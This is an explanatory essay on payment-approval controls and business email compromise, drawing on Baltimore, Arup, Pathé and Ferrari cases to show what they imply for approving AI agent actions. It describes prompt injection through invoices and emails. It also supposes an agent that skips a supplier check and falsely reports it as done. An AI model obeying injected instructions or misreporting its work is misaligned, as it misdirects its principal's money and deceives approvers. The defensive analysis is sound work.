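# What payment fraud and business email compromise teach about approving AI agent actions

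## How payment approval works and where an AI agent enters it

Payment approval is the step at which someone with authority over an organisation's money accepts or rejects a payment that someone else has requested. Companies, banks and public bodies have relied on it for decades, and criminals have long deceived the people who approve payments. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, now also request approval. An agent asks whether it may send an email, run a command or pay a bill, and a person clicks to allow or refuse. In both cases, someone who did not do the work must decide, from limited information and often in a hurry, whether an action should go ahead. Past payment fraud therefore shows how such decisions go wrong, though not all of its lessons apply to agents.

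### From invoice to bank transfer

Suppose a company owes a paper supplier $48,200. The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose money or authority the payment uses. The supplier emails an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable checks it against the order and the delivery note, then enters it for payment, which makes the clerk the requester. The approver is the manager who must approve the payment before the money is sent. Software can also be the approver, for instance by approving every invoice under $500.

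The bank account number for a payment normally comes from the vendor master file, the company's stored list of suppliers and their bank details, rather than from the invoice. A change to that file matters more than any single invoice because it affects every later payment to the supplier. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for ACH Electronic Payments* (2022) is written for local governments that pay through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the American network for batched bank transfers. It places an out-of-band check on these changes, which means confirming the request through a different channel from the one it came by. Usually an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, which is known as a callback. A manager then reviews the evidence of the check before anyone enters the new account.

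Dual approval comes later in the process and requires two people to approve a payment before it is released. In the auditor's version, one employee submits the payment file to the bank, and a second checks the transactions in it before releasing the money. The auditor's office also advises governments to bar staff who process invoices from editing the master file and from creating or approving payment files, so that nobody can both invent a supplier and pay it.

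Little can be done to recover a payment after it is released. ACH payments are final once the bank executes them. The paying bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank does not have to agree, and thieves usually move the funds out quickly.

These controls are common. The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasurers, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026 and found that 94% of organisations verify transfer requests by phoning the payee on a number from official records (AFP, 2026). The same share require a senior manager's signature above some threshold. More respondents rated the phone call very effective (63%) than the signature (52%). These ratings are opinions, not measured results, but one respondent described an incident that may explain them. A criminal took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which went through "in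 the normal way with all approval steps". A request to change the supplier's bank account also got into the system before the treasury department could confirm it. Approvers who compare a payment with the company's own records will not catch false details that are already in those records.

At another organisation in the survey, accounts payable did make the call, but used the phone number in the fraudulent email. The company lost nothing, by luck, because a fault in its system left the old account in place and a later payment to the criminal bounced.

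### Fraud that somebody approved

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over their email account, so that a payment goes to the wrong bank account. Unlike in most bank theft, someone with the authority to approve the payment does approve it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, uses this distinction as its main way of classifying fraud. In authorised fraud, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. In unauthorised fraud, a third party carries out the transaction without the account holder's authorisation. If a thief steals a company's online banking password and empties the account, the fraud is unauthorised, and a better-informed approver would not have helped because nobody asked an approver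 about the transaction.

The line between authorised and unauthorised fraud is not always clear. UK Finance describes criminals who talk customers into revealing one-time passcodes and then use the codes to make card payments themselves. Those losses count as unauthorised, although the customer was deceived into helping. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) also notes that newer scams increasingly blur the distinction.

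UK Finance also divides authorised fraud into two types. In "malicious redirection", which includes BEC, the payer means to pay a genuine payee, such as a solicitor handling a house purchase, but the money goes to a criminal. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money reaches the person the payer intended, but that person is a fraudster.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best count of BEC in the United States, based on complaints that victims file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, with reported losses of $3.047 billion out of $20.877 billion for all internet crime. Only investment fraud cost more. (The FBI counted 21,442 BEC complaints in 2024, a figure that secondary accounts sometimes give for 2025.) BEC made up about 2.5% of complaints and almost 15% of losses, or roughly $123,000 per complaint, against an average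 of $20,699 across all types.

These numbers leave out victims who never filed a complaint. Some of the 24,768 complaints may also concern payments that no one at the victim organisation approved, because the FBI's definition of BEC covers transfers carried out by breaking into computers as well as by deceiving people.

American BEC losses rose by about 10% in 2025. In Britain, the nearest categories, invoice and mandate scams (£41.3 million) and CEO fraud (£5.6 million), fell to their lowest levels in several years. UK Finance credits the decline to bank investment and customer education. The British figures come from cases that banks confirmed and the American ones from complaints, so the amounts are not directly comparable. Still, the fall in Britain is some evidence that countermeasures reduce redirection fraud. Malicious payee fraud there rose 35% to £437 million.

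Victims sometimes get their money back. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving all kinds of fraud and a total of $1.16 billion, and got banks to freeze 58% of that money. The figure covers only the cases the team acted on. In AFP's survey, 20% of the organisations that suffered payment fraud recovered none of what they lost.

Some 135 of the BEC complaints to the FBI, with losses of $30.3 million, mention criminals using AI to deceive people. That is surely an undercount, since a victim can't easily tell that a chatbot wrote an email. The people who approve a company's payments face a different problem when the company lets an AI agent request them.

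### The agent in the clerk's chair

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. The model itself only produces text, so developers wrap it in a program that supplies a written task and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, for example to open a mailbox, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done. To pay the paper supplier, an agent would open the invoice, look up the order, fetch the bank account from the master file and write a payment instruction with an amount, a payee and an account number.

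At that point the program can stop and show an approval prompt, a message asking a person to allow an action. It might read "Pay Harlow Paper $48,200, account ending 4471?", with buttons to allow or refuse and often another to allow all such actions from then on. Some products show the exact instruction that the program will carry out. Others show a summary written by the model, so the approver relies on the requester's own description of the action. A busy agent can also raise many prompts, and approvers tend to become less attentive as prompts accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue.

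The agent has a weakness that the clerk did not. The model receives both the principal's instructions and the contents of the invoice as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or an attachment, to make the agent follow them as if they came from its principal. Developers train models to disregard such instructions, but this does not always work. A clerk would find it very odd to see an order from "the finance director" in the small print of a supplier's invoice, but a model may comply with it.

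Replacing the clerk with an agent can also weaken the controls on payments. If one employee used to submit the payment file and another released it, having an agent submit it leaves only one person who looks at the payment. If the same agent can both prepare payments and edit the master file, it holds a combination of powers that the Washington auditors tell governments to keep separate. A company can avoid both changes by restricting the agent's tools and keeping two human approvers, but it can easily make them without noticing because it adopted the agent to save labour.

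An agent's request can be wrong in three ways. Someone may have deceived the agent, either by prompt injection or with the kind of forged email that fools clerks. The agent may have made a mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Or it may be pursuing something its principal does not want. For example, if training rewarded a model for finishing tasks quickly, an agent built on it might skip the supplier check and report it as done.

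The difference matters when the approver asks the agent for an explanation. A deceived agent will repeat the forger's story coherently and attach the forged email. If the agent made a mistake, a second look will often reveal it. In the third case, the approver cannot trust the explanation and needs evidence that the agent did not produce.

All three have human counterparts, but the fraud record covers some better than others. An agent that pursues its own ends is like a dishonest employee, who may add a fictitious supplier or replace a real supplier's bank details with their own, as the Washington State Auditor's Office warns. In AFP's survey, 3% of the organisations that experienced payment fraud named an insider as a source, while 70% named BEC and other fraudulent email. Insiders are harder to catch, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, we can learn much more from payment fraud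 about requesters who were deceived than about disloyal ones.

### Four questions for any approval

Whoever the requester is, an approver who says yes is relying on an answer to each of these:

1. Is the requester who it seems to be?
2. Is what is shown what will be executed?
3. Does the account belong to the intended payee?
4. Does the principal want this, given everything that led up to it?

A request from a genuine email address can still come from an impostor, as the hijacked supplier mailbox in AFP's survey shows. With an AI agent, the approver usually knows which program sent the approval prompt but not whose instructions it is carrying out.

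In the paper supplier's case, the second employee checks the same list of payments that the bank receives, provided nobody can alter the file in between. The Washington auditors therefore want payment files to be read-only, and advise staff to compare the bank's receipt with the original documents right after sending. An approval prompt that shows a model's summary gives a much weaker guarantee that the action executed will match what the approver saw.

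Between March and June 2026, Nacha, which governs the American ACH network, phased in a requirement that businesses sending payments have procedures for spotting those made under "False Pretenses". These are payments that someone brings about by misrepresenting their identity, their authority to act for someone else, or the ownership of the account to be credited. The rule does not require the check to happen before the payment goes through.

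Approvers often can't see the evidence about who owns an account. In April 2025, according to the FBI, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The bureau had asked banks to freeze that account a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent it $1.3 million. Because of that request, the receiving bank queried the city's transfer, and the city's bank was able to issue a recall. The city could not have learned from the payment instruction that the account was already under suspicion.

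What the principal wants is the hardest of the four to check. A duplicate payment of a real invoice comes from the right requester, appears correctly on the screen and reaches the supplier's own account, but the company still does not want it. Malicious payee fraud, which accounts for about three-quarters of British losses to authorised fraud, has the same structure. Nacha's definition excludes scams over fake or poor-quality goods, where the payee may be who the payer thinks. To judge whether the company wants a payment, the approver has to know what the company ordered, what it has already paid and, if an agent is asking, what the agent read before making the request. An approval box that shows only a payee, an amount and the last four digits of an account does not provide this information.

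## A changed bank account in Baltimore and the callback nobody made

In February and March 2025, the City of Baltimore sent $1,524,621 that it owed a contractor to a criminal's bank account. Three employees had between them approved the changes that replaced the contractor's account in the city's supplier records, and none of them had phoned the contractor to check. The city's inspector general, Isabel Mercedes Cumming, published an investigation that August. Cumming's staff had interviewed the employees, so we know more than usual about what each approver looked at.

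### Three approvals

The fraudster first wrote to city finance staff in October or November 2024, officials told The Baltimore Banner. On December 9, the city received a supplier contact form, which names a person who may act for a company in Workday, the software Baltimore uses to manage and pay its suppliers. According to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025), the form named someone who worked for the contractor. That person had no role in the company's finances, and the email address given was not a company address. An accounts payable employee approved the form two days later. The employee told investigators that the department's protocol did not include contacting the vendor or verifying email addresses.

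This approval gave the fraudster access to the contractor's Workday account. The same day, the fraudster began trying to change the bank details and submitted a fake voided check, a cancelled check that American businesses use to show their account number. The fraudster made another request on January 7, and two more employees approved it. Security Boulevard dates their approval to January 10, while CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* puts it in February. Both employees later said they could not recall seeing the voided check, according to Reutter's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025). The fraudster kept writing to ask for the new account to be made active, and one of the two approvers did this on February 19.

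The city paid $803,384 into the account on February 21, and the fraudster cashed it at once. The city sent a second payment, of $721,237, on March 10. This time the receiving bank noticed that the account holder's name did not match the intended payee and reported it. Accounts payable staff then contacted the contractor, who knew nothing about a new account. The city recovered the second payment but not the first. It also had to pay the contractor again, and it filed an insurance claim for the $803,384.

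Nobody had asked the contractor whether it had appointed this contact or wanted a new account. Everything the three employees could consult came from the fraudster, including the company's tax identification number, and officials said some of the documents used were easy to find online. Two of the employees forgot the voided check, but that probably made little difference, because a voided check proves only that someone can print a company's name above an account number.

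### Whether anybody broke a rule

Before the inspector general reported, the deputy comptroller, Erika McClammy, told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policies and that the fraudster had supplied all the proper documentation. She also said that a Starlink satellite connection had defeated the city's geofencing, which monitors where users connect from. Cumming's investigators found that Starlink had played no part. Cumming blamed "a lack of internal policies and procedures" for verifying vendors, and added that the department was not using controls introduced after earlier frauds.

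McClammy and Cumming agree more than they seem to. Accounts payable policy did not require a phone call, so employees who didn't make one were following the rules. That clears the employees, but it is a poor defence of the city, because its rules let the person requesting a change supply all the proof for it.

The city had once adopted a better rule. After an earlier loss, its finance director announced that staff would "independently verify bank changes with an executive-level employee" of the vendor, according to The Record's *Scammer steals $1.5 million from Baltimore by spoofing city vendor*. In January 2023, accounts payable moved from the Department of Finance to the Comptroller's Office. The director of accounts payable, Timothy Goldsby Jr., conceded that the earlier controls "were not fully institutionalized" before the move. Comptroller's Office leaders told investigators that the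 city may have changed its old accounting system after the earlier cases, but those changes did not carry over to Workday.

A company that hands its payables to an AI agent is making a similar move. Its clerks may have always phoned suppliers about new bank details, out of habit or because an old system required it, but the agent will not do so unless someone builds the step into the new process.

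### How to make a callback

JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise* calls the callback "the only true way to protect against BEC". That is too strong, since a bank's name check caught Baltimore's second payment, but the bank's instructions are clear. Combined with those in Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud*, a 2026 training video, they give roughly this procedure:

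1. Put the change on hold, and do not reply to the message that asked for it.
2. Find the supplier's phone number in the company's own records. Ignore any number in the email, the invoice or the attached documents.
3. Place the call yourself. Do not ask the supplier to ring you.
4. Speak to the person at the supplier who is accountable for the change, not to whoever picks up.
5. Go through all the details of the request aloud, including the account and routing numbers.
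6. Have someone confirm that the call took place, and took place correctly, before the change goes into the file.

The fourth step requires knowing who that person is. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Vendors Scams On The Rise* tells state departments to personally verify any important financial change with someone on the vendor's list of authorised signatories before making it. Baltimore's accounts payable staff kept no such lists in 2025, according to CBS News, although the inspector general had pointed out similar weaknesses twice before.

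The callback works because the caller picks the channel. A criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox can answer any email sent to it, but normally can't answer the supplier's office phone. In each of the failures below, either the criminal chose the channel or nobody made the call.

### How callbacks fail

Some employees call the wrong number to verify a change. Wells Fargo describes an accounts payable employee it calls Tom, who received an email about a new bank account that seemed to come from a known supplier. Tom was busy that day, so he rang the number in the email, got confirmation and changed the account. The company wired $620,000 the next day. A week later the real supplier phoned to ask where its payment was, and the company never recovered the money. Tom would probably have said in good faith that he had verified the change.

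Baltimore lost $376,213 in January 2021 after its payroll and accounting bureau accepted an incoming phone call as confirmation of a vendor's new bank details. A criminal had taken over the mailbox of an employee at the vendor, which the Mayor's Office of Children and Family Success paid every month. In December 2020 the bureau changed the vendor's bank details in response to emails from that mailbox and sent a payment the next day. The receiving bank recognised the transfer as fraudulent and returned it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Baltimore Conned Out of $375k* reports that two weeks later the criminal asked the city to try a third bank, and enclosed a bank letter and a voided check. Someone claiming to be the vendor's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department. The bureau paid two days after the new request. The criminal's bank later froze the $38,730 still in the account,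 according to CBS News' *OIG Report*.

JPMorgan Chase tells staff never to rely on incoming calls because a criminal who reads a supplier's email may well see the customer ask for a confirming call, and can then make one. In Baltimore, the call also seems to have outweighed much better evidence, since a bank had just rejected a payment to this "vendor" as fraudulent. Someone should have phoned the real vendor after that rejection, before the city considered another account.

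Calling the supplier on the right number can still fail if the person who answers checks the change by email. In JPMorgan Chase's example, a customer phones the supplier's accounting department and reaches a genuine employee, who doesn't know about the change and emails the chief financial officer to ask. A criminal who controls the officer's mailbox replies that the change is fine, and the employee unknowingly gives the customer a false confirmation. The customer can prevent this by insisting on speaking to the officer. Hijacked mailboxes are common enough to plan for. In AFP's survey, 39% of organisations reported receiving genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

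A criminal can also change the company's own records first. In April 2019 someone sent Baltimore a form to change a vendor's bank and point of contact, and an employee processed it. According to the Baltimore Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020), the city then made two deposits totalling $62,377.50 into the new account, the first on May 3. The city learned of the fraud only when the unpaid vendor complained, and the inspector general received that complaint on August 27. Investigators could not immediately tell who had made the change, because nobody had switched on the accounting system's audit function.

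After a change like that, an employee who follows the callback procedure and uses the contact on file may be calling the criminal. The 2024 fraud also began with a contact form, ten weeks before the bank account changed. Any new phone number, email address or contact person should therefore get its own callback, made to the details already on file. Baltimore has since begun emailing suppliers before anyone changes their profiles, but these alerts will help only if they go to the old contact.

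The simplest failure is to assume that a colleague made the call. In the 2021 case, the accounting bureau had no list of people authorised to act for vendors and relied on the Mayor's Office, which was itself corresponding with the hijacked mailbox. In a web version of its advice, J.P. Morgan warns of a related mistake, in which a customer asked about a suspicious payment may tell the bank that it followed its procedure without checking whether anyone did. Before replying, the customer should look for a record of the call that shows the number dialled and who answered. If an AI agent reports the call, that record should come from the phone system.

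### How often firms call, and what it prevents

Nearly every company in AFP's survey has a callback policy, and 96% have a policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts. The phone call was the only measure on the list that no respondent rated worse than "somewhat effective".

These figures measure whether organisations have a policy, which is easier than following one. An organisation could answer yes to AFP's question and still employ someone like Tom. Baltimore's finance department could presumably have answered yes in 2022, shortly after announcing its new rule. About three-fifths of AFP's respondents work for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and practice in a small firm or a town hall may be much looser. Trustpair's *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses* found that 13% of American companies have no process for validating suppliers' bank accounts,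 and only 32% validate them continuously or in real time. Trustpair sells software for validating accounts, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

Neither survey measures how much fraud callbacks prevent. Measuring that would require comparing losses at similar firms that do and do not call, or introducing callbacks in some offices before others. Even if AFP reported losses by control, its data could hardly support such a comparison, because only 6% of respondents, fewer than 30 organisations, have no callback policy. Firms that skip callbacks probably also differ in other ways that affect fraud.

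The case for callbacks therefore rests on reasoning and on cases like Baltimore's. The reasoning is good, though I would not put a percentage on how much callbacks help. In the 2025 fraud, the contractor knew nothing of the change, and its staff said so as soon as the city contacted them. A call to the company's known number in December would very likely have exposed the false contact. I am less confident that busy employees will keep making the call properly when almost every request is honest. A company could test this by sending its staff false change requests and counting how many phone the supplier.

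### Why three approvers saw no more than one

In Baltimore, one employee approved the contact, two more approved the bank account, and the Comptroller's Office then released the payments. If each had separately checked whether the request was genuine, the fraudster would have had to get past several checks.

Each approval made the next one easier, although nobody had learned anything new about the contractor since December. The first employee accepted an outsider as the contractor's representative. The request for a new bank account then came from a contact the city had already approved, through the contractor's own Workday account, so the second and third employees had less reason to be suspicious than the first. By the time the city paid, the fraudulent account was on file, and a person comparing the payment with the supplier record would have found that they matched.

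The receiving bank interrupted the fraud because it knew, from a source other than the Workday record, who held the account. A fourth employee reading that record would not have known this.

Mobile, Alabama, lost $14.7 million in a similar way in October 2026. *Mobile's finance chief says scammers worked City Hall for months* (Everett, 2026) reports the finance director Logan Gewin Jr.'s account to the city council. A false vendor made contact in May, copied in people with real names, and over the next couple of months built enough trust to get vendor information changed. During the exchange, someone at the city sent the false vendor an invoice from the real one. Gewin said the invoice helped make the correspondence look legitimate as it moved up the chain, and that the correspondence also looked legitimate to "some of the other people" because it had gone on for two months. On October 2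 the city paid what looked like its regular monthly instalment to the builder of a $300 million arena.

Senior staff in Mobile therefore saw a file that looked more convincing than the original request. It contained a real invoice and a long, cordial correspondence, neither of which showed who owned the bank account. Approvers further from the first contact saw more supporting documents and had more difficulty seeing that all of them depended on one unverified identity. The mayor, Spiro Cheriogotis, said afterwards that the city had allowed someone to update account information "without proper verification".

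Cheriogotis has proposed paying any amount "with two commas in it", meaning $1 million or more, by paper check. This may slow criminals down, but 58% of AFP's respondents reported fraud involving checks, the highest share for any payment method, compared with 25% for wire transfers. Handing the check to someone at the builder's known office would serve as out-of-band verification, but posting it to the address in the supplier file would not if a criminal can change that address.

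Dual approval is still worth having. It stops a dishonest employee from paying a friend, and it makes a single stolen password less useful. It can also catch a slip that is visible on the screen, such as an extra zero. But a second approver will miss a false entry in the supplier file for the same reason as the first, so the two are not independent checks.

Companies could easily repeat what happened in Baltimore with AI agents. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's email and enters the new account, a second agent compares the entry with the attached bank letter, and a manager then gets an approval prompt that lists two completed checks. Both agents did their work correctly, but all their evidence came from the same email. A single check against outside evidence, such as a call to the supplier on a number that neither agent can edit, would be more useful to the manager.

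Showing approvers where each part of a request came from would also help. In February 2025, the employee about to activate the new account in Baltimore could have seen that the contact had been added ten weeks earlier, that the email address did not belong to the company, and that there was no record of anyone speaking to the contractor. The first two facts were already in the city's files.

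## The Arup video call and how doubtful approvers are persuaded

No employee in Baltimore is known to have doubted the contractor's new bank account before a bank raised the alarm. Other approvers have had doubts from the start and paid anyway. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, was suspicious of a message supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked like colleagues, and afterwards sent HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to criminals.

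### The call in Hong Kong

The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply from the Secretary for Security to the city's legislature in June 2024. It does not name Arup, which had confirmed in May that it was the victim. A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office emailed an employee an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee later authorised transfers to five local bank accounts. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that police counted 15 transfers and said everyone else on the call was fake.

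Police believe the fraudster made the video beforehand from public footage of the officer, so the employee and the fraudster never interacted during the meeting. The employee told police that the fake officer spent most of the time giving instructions and ended the call in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The fraudster then sent further payment instructions by instant message. The employee could probably have exposed the recording by asking a question that the fraudster had not expected.

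Police said the employee's suspicions faded when he saw people who "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized" (CNN, quoted in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*). The fraudster had proposed the meeting in the opening message, but the employee took it as confirmation. It seemed to be good confirmation because it showed several familiar faces and came by a different channel from the email.

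The video call fits the usual definition of an out-of-band check, and an employee filling in a verification form could honestly have cited it. The Standard reported that the fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible. The story was consistent across channels because the same people controlled them all. A callback works because the approver picks the channel, so the definition needs to include that condition.

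The employee discovered the fraud by speaking to head office about a week after the first contact (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). Arup said that its internal systems had not been compromised, so its real phone lines and email were presumably available throughout that week.

The method worked again within months. In May 2024, an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with someone posing as the chief financial officer, then sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe this fraudster also played altered footage.

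### Two doubtful executives in Amsterdam

The public record of the Arup employee's doubts is little more than a sentence from the police. A published court ruling records the doubts at Pathé Nederland, the Dutch arm of a French cinema group, because its finance director went to court over his dismissal after a €19.2 million fraud.

On March 8, 2018, Dertje Meijer, the managing director of Pathe NL, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive of the French parent company, asking whether the accounting firm KPMG had been in touch. After speaking to the finance director, Edwin Slutter, Meijer asked the sender for contact details and said nobody had called, according to DutchNews.nl's *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018). The fraudster then claimed that the group was buying a company in Dubai and needed a confidential payment of €826,521.

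*Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018) draws on the ruling to describe Meijer's doubts. She was surprised that the request had come to the Dutch subsidiary, and asked whether the payment could go ahead without the supervisory board. The fraudster assured her he would deal with that. She forwarded the correspondence to Slutter and remarked that it was strange. The next day the fraudster sent a document bearing the names and signatures of the French chief executive and the family shareholders.

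When the fraudster asked for a second payment, of €2,479,563, Meijer asked to discuss it by phone. The fraudster refused, saying a call would breach KPMG's standards. Slutter read the exchange, called it a "curious process" and said he had never experienced anything like it. They made the payment, and others followed until March 27.

Meijer was right to want a phone call, but she asked the fraudster for it. She could have called the chief executive in Paris without asking permission, using a number she already had. The fraudster's refusal was also a warning, since a chief executive who is spending millions through a subsidiary can normally spare its managing director a few minutes.

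Slutter had spent years as an accountant at KPMG, the firm whose standards supposedly ruled out the phone call. He was about as well qualified as a second approver could be, and he too found the process odd, but he was judging it from the emails Meijer forwarded. Each could also see that the other was puzzled but going along with it, which may have reassured them.

The fraud ended because Pathé Nederland ran out of its own money. It made the later payments from a cash pool shared across the French group, and on March 28 the Paris headquarters asked what the withdrawals were for. One round of phone calls exposed the fraud. Headquarters knew whether the group was buying a company in Dubai, so nobody there had to recognise a suspicious email.

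Outside investigators found no evidence that either executive took part in the fraud or knew of it. Although Slutter had ignored several red flags, the court held that Pathé should not have dismissed him on the spot. It awarded him his salary until his contract ended that December.

### The book title

A Ferrari executive handled a similar approach better in July 2024. Bloomberg's *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) relies on unnamed insiders, though Bloomberg did see the messages. Ferrari declined to comment.

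The executive received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but not from his usual number. He then got a phone call in a live imitation of Vigna's voice, with the right southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential, and that he needed a currency-hedge transaction carried out. The executive thought he heard something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologised and said he had to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

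The executive got a reliable answer without leaving the criminal's channel, because the caller could imitate how Vigna spoke but did not know what Vigna had said in a private conversation. At Arup and Pathé, by contrast, the approvers were reassured only by faces, signatures and explanations, all of which the fraudster could produce.

Hong Kong's police recommend questions of this kind, and also suggest asking people on a video call to turn their heads, to expose flaws in a faked image. These flaws will become rarer as the software improves. A question about a private conversation does not depend on them, but a criminal who has been reading the chief executive's email may know the answer if the conversation took place by email. Even a correct answer would have shown only that the caller was Vigna, not that the bank account in the payment instruction belonged to the right company.

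The Ferrari question would not work on an AI agent. An agent that has followed a prompt injection is still the company's agent, with the same memory and login, so it would give the right book title. An approver who asks it whether a payment is in order is doing roughly what Meijer did when she questioned the sender.

### Authority, secrecy, urgency and agreement

In all three cases the fraudster posed as a chief executive or chief financial officer. That rank makes people more willing to comply and an unusual request more plausible, since chief executives do sometimes buy companies in secret.

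Fraudsters also demand secrecy to keep the target from checking. "No one else must be made aware of it for now," the fraudster wrote to Meijer. An employee who accepts that instruction can no longer phone head office without seeming to disobey it. The fake Vigna asked for discretion too, and the fake officer at Arup called the transactions confidential. Companies can weaken this pressure with a written rule that no executive may exempt a payment from verification. An employee who calls to check is then following policy and doesn't have to accuse the boss of being an impostor.

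Urgency probably mattered less than general advice about fraud suggests. The payments at Arup took about a week, and those at Pathé continued until 19 days after the first email. The approvers had plenty of time to make a phone call, but they had no reason to call that outweighed the reassurance they had already received.

Apparent agreement among colleagues was strongest at Arup, where The Standard reported four to six other people on the call. Police said earlier scams had mostly used one-to-one video calls. At Pathé, the shareholders' signatures and the mentions of KPMG similarly suggested that other responsible people had reviewed and approved the deal.

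Researchers have measured the effects of some of these pressures, though mostly on whether people click links rather than whether they make payments. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* analyses nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when a message invoked authority. With only nine emails, which presumably differed in other ways too, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from authority alone. Studies also disagree about whether authority or urgency is stronger. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* cites work from 2020 in which urgency drew more responses than authority, and earlier research that ranked authority first. The case that secrecy matters rests on incidents like Pathé's and on the fact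 that secrecy discourages people from asking.

These pressures change when an AI agent makes the request. The agent does not outrank its approver, so any authority it invokes is someone else's, as when it reports that the finance director wants a bill paid today. A request for secrecy ought to look bizarre coming from office software. But apparent agreement is easy to produce, because several agents can all check the same false email.

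### Whether training helps

The usual advice after such cases is to train staff to spot the warning signs. The best recent evidence on such training comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees, who had been randomly assigned to five groups. Employees in four groups saw some form of training page if they clicked the link in an email, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

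Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for a fake change to the vacation policy. On the vacation email, 31.0% of untrained employees clicked, and the rates in the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked on at least one link. The compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, as people who had just taken it failed about as often as people who were overdue.

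One reason is that employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but didn't finish it. Some of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues think the exercises also helped, since employees who finished a static page showed no such improvement. They suggest earlier studies found larger benefits because many used volunteers, who spent several minutes on the material.

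Training may even do some harm. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier randomised experiment by Lain and colleagues, in which employees trained after a mistake later failed more often than untrained ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked.

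Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so there is no data on what would have happened without one. The effect largely disappeared when the page used an emotional appeal or a simple rule of thumb, or explicitly urged employees to report suspicious messages.

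None of these experiments tested payments, so the results are only indirect evidence about approvers. Most of the hospital's employees do not approve invoices, and someone deciding whether to send €2 million has more time and more procedures to rely on than a nurse reading an email about vacation days. A finance department might therefore do better.

Still, Arup, Pathé and Ferrari also give reason to doubt that failing to spot the signs is the main problem, because somebody in each company did spot them. The Ferrari executive then asked for a fact that the caller could not supply, while the others accepted an answer from the person they suspected. Three famous cases can't show how common this is, and cases in which the approver never had a doubt are less likely to become well known. But these three suggest that training should spend less time on recognising fraud and more on what to do once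 something seems odd: whom to phone, on which number, and who may hold the payment in the meantime.

AI-written messages strengthen that argument. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Hydari and colleagues compared them with human-written ones, so their results do not show how much worse employees do against messages written by language models. But at the hospital, the most persuasive email fooled 29 percentage points more of its recipients than the least persuasive one, about 17 times the average benefit of training. If language models let ordinary criminals write as well as the best ones, even a modest part of that difference would cancel out the benefit of training.

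Clumsy spelling and odd phrasing were never reliable signs of fraud, and a criminal can now easily remove them with a chatbot. At Pathé, the warning signs were that someone wanted money sent to a new account in Dubai, wanted it kept secret, and would not come to the phone. Better writing does not remove these signs, because the fraud depended on them. A company can also catch a request to pay a new account without relying on anyone's suspicion, by having its payment system hold every such transfer until an employee has made a callback.

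## SIM swaps and the loss of the second channel

A callback protects a company only if the right person answers the phone. Similarly, when banks and websites text a code to a customer before accepting a login or payment, they assume the customer is the one who receives it. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the criminal holds, and can then receive those calls and texts.

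### Why a texted code seemed independent

Suppose a criminal has infected a customer's computer and knows her bank password. The bank can't tell from the password who is logging in, so it texts a random code to her phone and asks for it on the login page. The criminal can't read the phone, so the login fails.

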